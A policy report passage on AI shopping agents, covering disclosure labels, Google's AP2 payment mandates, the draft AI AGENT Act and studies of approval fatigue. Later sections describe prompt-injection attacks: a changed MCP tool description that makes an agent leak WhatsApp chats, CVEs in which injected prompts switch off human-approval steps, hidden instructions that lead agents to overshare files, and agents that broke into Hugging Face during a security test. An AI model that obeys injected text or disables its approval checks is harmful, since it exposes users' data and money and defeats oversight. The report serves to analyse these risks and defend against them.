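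Companies may be more willing to accept the sales lost through disclosure where the alternative to a bot is no service at all. *Selling in the Wild* cites a 2025 field study by Fang and colleagues in which a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions raised sales by 16.3 percent compared with offering no help. A shop could lose some of that gain through disclosure and still sell more than it would without the chatbot. Luo and colleagues also found that the loss was smaller among customers with experience of AI, so disclosure may reduce sales less as more people get used to agents.

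Companies' accounts of their own disclosure are unreliable. In a 2026 survey by the communications company Twilio, reported by Aissist, 81 percent of brands said their AI identifies itself immediately, but only 22 percent of consumers said it does. Some brands may be exaggerating, but consumers may also miss the notices or be thinking of other companies' bots.

### Do people stop noticing?

People may soon ignore the notices that Article 50 requires. Because of this risk, the Commission warns providers about "banner blindness" and accepts a single notice in most cases.

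In the British experiment, participants noticed and remembered the label, but it did not change how far the chatbot persuaded them. Making the label bigger or repeating it would therefore probably not help. The experiment lasted only one conversation, however, so it did not test whether the label's effect changes over many. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that even the fuller notice might lose its effect as people get used to it.

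A notice also has purposes other than reducing persuasion. Someone who knows that the caller is an AI can hang up, ask for a person or be more careful about what they reveal. The experiment required everyone to chat for at least two rounds, so participants could not leave immediately. A waiter who hears the same notice from thirty agents a day will stop paying attention to it, but will already know what it means. The notice does that waiter little harm, and it still helps one who has never received such a call.

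The Commission's request that agents disclose whom they act for may prove more useful than the AI label, because people often can't guess this themselves. A tenant learns more from hearing that a friendly caller is acting for the landlord than from hearing that it is an AI. The disclosure adds less in a negotiation, where everyone already assumes that the buyer's agent wants a low price. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr go further and want persuasive chatbots to disclose their aims and instructions. Because a company could misstate these, they want the disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

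## Payment mandates and the AI AGENT Act: proving that a user consented

An agent can truthfully tell a shop that it acts for a customer even if the customer never agreed to the purchase. Shops and banks therefore want proof of consent, meaning a person's informed and revocable permission for a particular act or use of data. Google and the card companies are developing mandates, digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to do. The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would let users send agents to large websites and give the agents duties that users cannot waive.

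### Three consents

Suppose a customer asks Errandly's agent to book a hotel for a weekend with a friend. The agent searches the customer's inbox and finds the friend's message about dates, which also mentions a knee operation. It then books a room with step-free access on the hotel's website. Three different consents are involved:

- The customer's consent to what the agent does, which here means spending money on a room.
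- The website's consent to the agent's visit, which was the issue in Amazon v. Perplexity.
- The friend's consent to the use of the message. The friend wrote to the customer and never agreed that Errandly's software could process a medical detail.

Payment mandates record the customer's consent, but only for purchases. Signed web requests help a website decide whether to allow an agent. The AI AGENT Act addresses both the customer's and the website's consent, and would often override a large website's refusal.

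None of these proposals requires the friend's consent. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a draft published by Senator Mark Warner's office, would protect the friend indirectly by limiting what an agent may do with "user data", which it defines as information collected by an online service that can be linked to a specific person. That person apparently doesn't have to be the agent's user, so Errandly could not sell the news of the knee operation or use it for advertising. But the friend could not object to the agent reading the message, and the draft's complaints procedure mentions only users, platforms and agents. Limits on use are probably more practical than consent, since an agent that had to ask every correspondent before opening an inbox would be nearly useless.

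### One purchase with a price limit

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". The purchase would go roughly as follows.

1. The agent repeats the request back to the user and drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what to buy and where, and the payment mandate covers how to pay and how much. Both are "open", which means that they set limits and leave the exact purchase for later.
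2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in a banking app, shows the user the limits. It has to run on ordinary code and not on a language model. The user confirms with a fingerprint, for example, and the software signs both mandates. They include the agent's public key, so no other program can use them.
3. The price falls to $95. The agent asks the shop for a checkout, and the shop signs a statement of the item and the price.
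4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this exact purchase with its own key. Both contain a hash of the shop's signed statement.
5. The credential provider, which is the bank or digital wallet that supplies the card details, compares the closed payment mandate with the open one. If the purchase is within the limits, it issues a payment token.
6. The shop makes the same comparison for the checkout mandates. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase, and the shop and the processor return signed receipts.

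The user's limits might look like this:

| Limit | Value | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One pair of these shoes, in red or blue | The shop |
| Seller | Either of two named shops | The shop and the credential provider |
| Amount | At most 9,999 cents | The credential provider and, where involved, the card network |
| Card | The user's debit card | The credential provider |
| Expiry | The end of the month | The shop and the credential provider |

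Within these limits, the agent may choose the colour, the shop and the moment to buy. AP2 puts the price limit in the payment mandate, which goes to the bank, so that each party sees only the limits it has to check. A shop that knew the user would pay $99.99 would have little reason to charge $95. However, AP2 allows one company to play several roles, so a shop that processes its own payments might still see the limit.

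Mandates work well for limits that ordinary software can check. Another of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. A bank can check the price, but a shop can check the seats only if someone has turned "near the main stage" into a list of acceptable tickets. A shop that is unsure what the user wants can require the user to come back and confirm.

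The expiry date is also a compromise. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish the task, and the documentation's sample mandate for a pair of gold trainers lasts one hour. A user waiting for a sale may need a mandate that lasts for weeks, which gives an attacker more time to interfere with the agent.

### Who bears the loss when the agent errs

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats mandates and receipts as evidence for disputes but leaves resolving them outside its scope. The evidence would settle some cases easily. If the bank approved a $140 payment under a $99.99 limit, the signed records would show that it had not made a required check. If the shop sent different shoes, they would not match its own signed statement.

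It is harder to say who should pay if the agent misunderstands the request and lists a child's size, and the user signs without noticing. Every signature is valid and every check succeeds, so the evidence suggests the user is responsible. According to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, an earlier version of AP2 included an illustrative liability table that separated wrong choices the user had approved from those the user had not.

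Existing law doesn't settle the matter either. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the rules on unauthorised payments are only partly analogous to cases where an agent exceeds its instructions. The card networks will probably decide many of these cases under their own rules, and AP2 is partly meant to give them the evidence they need.

### Visa, Mastercard and the FIDO Alliance

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to work alongside AP2. The scheme keeps a tamper-proof log and lets users authorise and control what their agents buy. Mastercard completed agent-led business transactions in Australia and New Zealand in April 2026, according to DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance*.

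Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which dates from October 2025, uses signed web requests to help a shop decide whether to admit an agent. Mastercard's scheme helps show what the user agreed to, so a shop could reasonably want both.

On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for standards that replace passwords, announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent (PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*). A group chaired by Mastercard and Visa is basing common specifications on them. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a second group, on authentication (FIDO Alliance). One of the vice-chairs is from Amazon, which blocks other companies' shopping agents from its own store.

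This work continues, and AP2 remains voluntary. But the card companies already use contracts to make shops follow their security standard, and they could require payment mandates the same way. Few other agent standards have sponsors with that much power.

### What the AI AGENT Act would do

A mandate shows that the user wants to buy something, but doesn't oblige the shop to deal with the agent. Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, published on 29 June 2026, would require this of platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. The name stands for Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer. Users could appoint an agent to shop, post content or manage their accounts "on the same terms as a user".

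An agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC could initially let providers vouch for themselves, and then it or a certification body would have 180 days to evaluate them. A bad agent might therefore operate for months before anyone examined it. People who run an agent only for themselves also count as providers, so hobbyists would have to register.

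Platforms would have to offer registered agents an interface on fair and non-discriminatory terms, but could charge fees in proportion to their costs. They could refuse an agent if it was unregistered, if it repeatedly helped fraudsters, or if its user had withdrawn permission. They could also set security standards, but would have to report each refusal on these grounds to the FTC and explain it to the provider, which could appeal.

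The agent would owe its user several duties. It would have to:

- protect the user's data and not use it for advertising or profiling;
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense or causing foreseeable harm;
- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations;
- act with ordinary care and keep records that the user can inspect;
- get specific permission before passing its authority to another company's agent.

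These duties could not be waived by contract or "by any form of user consent", including acceptance of a provider's terms of service.

The FTC could recognise independent certification bodies, but not one that got most of its revenue from a single platform or agent provider. A certified agent would be presumed to have complied with its duties unless evidence showed otherwise. The FTC would enforce the Act and count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines.

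NIST, which already has an initiative on agent standards, would have 180 days to identify open protocols for delegation or publish model standards. These would have to support permissions that are limited in scope, that websites can verify and that users can revoke in real time. AP2 could meet some of these requirements for purchases, but the draft also covers messaging, social media and personal finance.

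### The case for the Act and the objections

The summary from Senator Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act*, argues that guaranteed access would let start-ups compete with the largest technology companies and let users switch agents freely. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, from Tech Policy Press, adds that agents could help people find better deals and get past manipulative website designs.

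The Act would also make it less risky for an agent to identify itself. A registered agent would have to be recognisable, but a large platform could no longer refuse it merely because it competed with the platform's own agent. This arrangement is better than what either Amazon or Perplexity sought in court.

However, Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address agents that operate the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Comet does. The bill assumes that agents will use a separate access point. A developer that disliked the registry could keep its agent in the user's browser, where the appeals court's ruling gives it some protection.

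The firm's main objection is that the bill doesn't allocate losses. An agent asked to "book a good hotel in New York" could book a much more expensive room than the user expected. The bill doesn't determine who would pay the difference, or when an agent's agreement legally binds its user. The June draft left these questions to a group of federal agencies, which would propose ways to prevent harm from fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake". The group's remit covered harm to businesses and the government but did not mention consumers.

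Prompt injection makes the gap worse. Sellers will write their pages to appeal to agents, and it may be hard to distinguish advertising from an attack. An interface that admits many companies' agents also gives attackers more targets. Warner introduced the bill on the same day that OpenAI reported that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Those agents were part of a security test, so the incident is weak evidence about shopping agents, but it does support the bill's requirements for records and for a way to cut off a dangerous agent.

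Warner introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026 as part of a larger set of AI proposals (*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026)). Davis Wright Tremaine's description of the bill matches the main parts of the June draft. The bill is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee.

### A harmless tool that changed after approval

*WhatsApp MCP Exploited*, a demonstration from April 2025 by the security company Invariant Labs, shows how an agent can misuse a permission that its user really gave. The agent could read and send WhatsApp messages through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The user also installed a second tool, which promised a random fact of the day.

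The second tool had a harmless description when the user approved it. The next time it started, its server replaced the description with hidden instructions that made the agent use the WhatsApp tool to send the user's chat history to the attacker's number. The agent never had to run the fact-of-the-day tool, because it reads the descriptions of all its tools. Some programs showed users the original description but did not tell them when it changed.

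The agent still asked for confirmation before it sent the message. The confirmation box showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a one-word greeting. The stolen messages came after a long row of spaces, so users would see them only if they scrolled to the right. In a second experiment, the attacker needed no tool and obtained the user's contacts by sending a WhatsApp message that contained similar instructions.

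The demonstration shows that a user's consent to a tool can go out of date as soon as the tool changes. A program could deal with that by asking the user to approve the tool again whenever its description changes. The chat history also included messages from other people, who hadn't approved anything. Invariant Labs sells protection against such attacks, and its demonstration doesn't show how often they happen.

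### CVE-2026-78379: a consent failure filed as a vulnerability

In the WhatsApp case the user saw a misleading question, but an attacker can sometimes stop the question from appearing. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a free package for building agents, includes a tool that asks a person for approval before running Python code on the agent's computer. AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) explains how a crafted prompt could bypass this step. A second tool, which runs several others in one go, could pass the Python tool a setting that turned off the approval request.

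Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.5 by reading the setting only from the computer's configuration, which the operator controls and the model does not. It rated the vulnerability 9.2 under CVSS 4.0 and 8.1 under CVSS 3.1. The record that CIRCL reproduces lists no known exploitation and classifies the flaw as prompt injection (CWE-1427).

This was the second such bypass in a month. AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026), published on 3 August, describes a tool in the same package that runs operating-system commands and whose approval step the model could turn off directly. Through a similar flaw in a program called MoviePilot, injected text could make the model mark a dangerous command as already confirmed. According to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-56074*, PraisonAI, another agent program, saved only the name of an approved tool, so once a user had approved one harmless command, later commands could run without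 asking the user.

A CVE number suits these flaws because developers can permanently fix the approval step, even if the model still follows injected instructions. It is much harder to file a vulnerability report when the approval request appears correctly and the user approves it without reading it.

### How often people approve without looking

Developers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. But in a test with 1,053 paid testers, the organisers replaced one request partway through a session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5 percent when it came after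 50 or more requests.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested requests that look harmless in isolation. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction misleads the agent into copying the full invoices into a file and then asking to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, but the file contains more than the totals the user agreed to share.

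Eighty volunteers judged unsafe and legitimate requests. They approved 55 percent of the unsafe ones with an ordinary prompt, and 24 percent with a screen that repeated the user's original restriction and showed where the file's contents came from.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests. One group approved or refused each action. Another group first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

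| Study | Reviewers | Unsafe or unrequested actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers, one dangerous command each | 86 percent |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 55 percent |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest screen | 20 volunteers | 24 percent |
| Yan, every action | 34 people | 40 percent |
| Yan, standing rules | 35 people | 67 percent of those they were asked about |

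The percentages are not directly comparable. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and its testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Users might welcome some of the actions in Yan's study. In the group that reviewed every action, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce their trip publicly.

Better warnings still seem to help only partly. In a third group in Yan's study, a model checked the actions and referred all seven unrequested ones to the user, but people approved 46 percent of them anyway. Hossain and colleagues' most detailed screen raised the typical decision time from 16 to 33 seconds, and people also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. A plain log with the same facts did almost as well, and the difference could be due to chance.

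Standing rules did worst in Yan's study because people avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent asked about. A payment mandate should be less prone to this, since the user must set an amount in advance and a bank enforces it.

Users also turn off requests for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it studied, and in 80 of them the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver work rather than growing trust.

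Anthropic has responded by asking users for approval less often. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans have used an automated check to decide whether to allow an action. In the test with paid testers, the check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. This is probably safer if software catches more of them than people do. But a user who never saw the individual actions has agreed only to the general task, so a log of permitted actions is no longer evidence that the user consented to each one.

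### What a valid signature cannot show

A valid mandate shows that someone with the right key approved certain limits and that nobody has changed them since. AP2 also lets an agent's developer sign with its own key after the user approves, in which case the bank relies on the developer's statement that the user agreed.

The signature can't show that the user understood the limits. The agent drafts the mandate, and hidden text on a product page could make the agent add a fraudulent shop to the list of permitted sellers. The trusted surface would display the list accurately, but a user who approves nearly everything would probably sign the mandate.

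A signature also cannot show that no attacker manipulated the agent afterwards. If a planted review steers the agent to a seller that charges $99.99 instead of one that charges $95, every check still succeeds. The mandate proves that the user approved the limits, not that they wanted every purchase that fits within them. AP2's documentation overstates this when it describes a mandate as "non-repudiable proof of intent".

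A mandate is more useful as a cap on losses. If a user has several open mandates, each with a limit *L* per purchase and a maximum number of purchases *n*, the most a hijacked agent can spend is the sum of *L* × *n* over all of them. A mandate for one pair of shoes at $99.99 and another for ten weekly grocery orders of up to $80 would expose the user to a loss of up to $899.99. An overall grocery budget of $300, which AP2 also supports, would reduce this to $399.99. The cap holds whatever an attacker writes, as long as the banks and shops make their checks and keep count, but it does not protect the user's address or messages.

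Strong proof of consent can also work against a user whom an attacker has tricked, because the bank can point to the signature. The AI AGENT Act would help that user somewhat, since a signature could not waive the agent's duty to avoid foreseeable harm. But the June draft leaves enforcement to the FTC and doesn't specify whether the user would get the money back.
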